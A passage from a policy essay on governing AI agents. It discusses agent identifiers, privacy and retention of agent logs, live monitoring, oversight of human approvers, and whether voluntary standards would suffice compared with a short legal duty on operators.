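Compulsory identifiers would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. If useful websites accepted only agents from a few approved companies, someone who speaks an uncommon language or has an unusual task might find no suitable agent. Chan and colleagues suggest supporting free, open-source identifier systems to reduce this risk, and concentrating on business uses and dangerous services. That focus seems right for ordinary hobby projects, although it would leave some private agents with no known operator.

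### Privacy

An agent's log can contain a lot of private information. The office agent's log would include customers' addresses, private remarks in e-mails and perhaps a worker's sick note. If someone uses an agent for most daily tasks, its log records much of what that person does each day. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such logs for surveillance. They suggest giving most investigators only totals or anonymous records, and releasing names when there is a compelling need.

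How long to keep logs is harder to settle. Some harm takes months to appear, which favours keeping them for a long time, but EU data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Live monitoring avoids part of this conflict because it can block a suspicious action without storing every message, though investigators then have less evidence if the monitor misses something.

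Monitoring the overseers also creates a privacy problem. Measuring how quickly a clerk approves payments may reveal inattention, but it also gives the employer a detailed record of the clerk's work. A law that required such measurements should limit their use to checking the approval process. Otherwise, a clerk might reject harmless payments to look careful.

### Whether guidance and standards would be enough

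There is a reasonable case for leaving these duties to guidance. Agents change quickly, and Singapore revised its framework less than four months after launching it, faster than any legislature could easily act. Technical standards can also specify details that are poorly suited to legislation, such as the format of an identifier. Chan and colleagues did not recommend implementing their own measures immediately, and favoured exploring voluntary standards to learn where the measures work.

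Gardhouse and Oueslati likewise propose harmonised standards and AI Office guidance to close the gaps they see in the AI Act. They want the standards to cover how people can oversee autonomous agents, how to manage data that an agent collects continuously, and what accuracy means for a task with no single correct answer. These would be useful, but the standards would support duties that apply to high-risk systems, and the guidance would be for providers of models with systemic risk, so neither would require the software firm or the wholesaler to do anything about the office agent.

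The firms could still follow the standards voluntarily, and many probably would if customers or insurers asked them to. But voluntary standards are weak where outsiders bear the harm. For agents that can cause such harm, a short legal duty to name a responsible person, provide a way to stop the agent and respond to warnings would achieve more than another voluntary framework. Standards could then supply the technical details and be updated as agents change.
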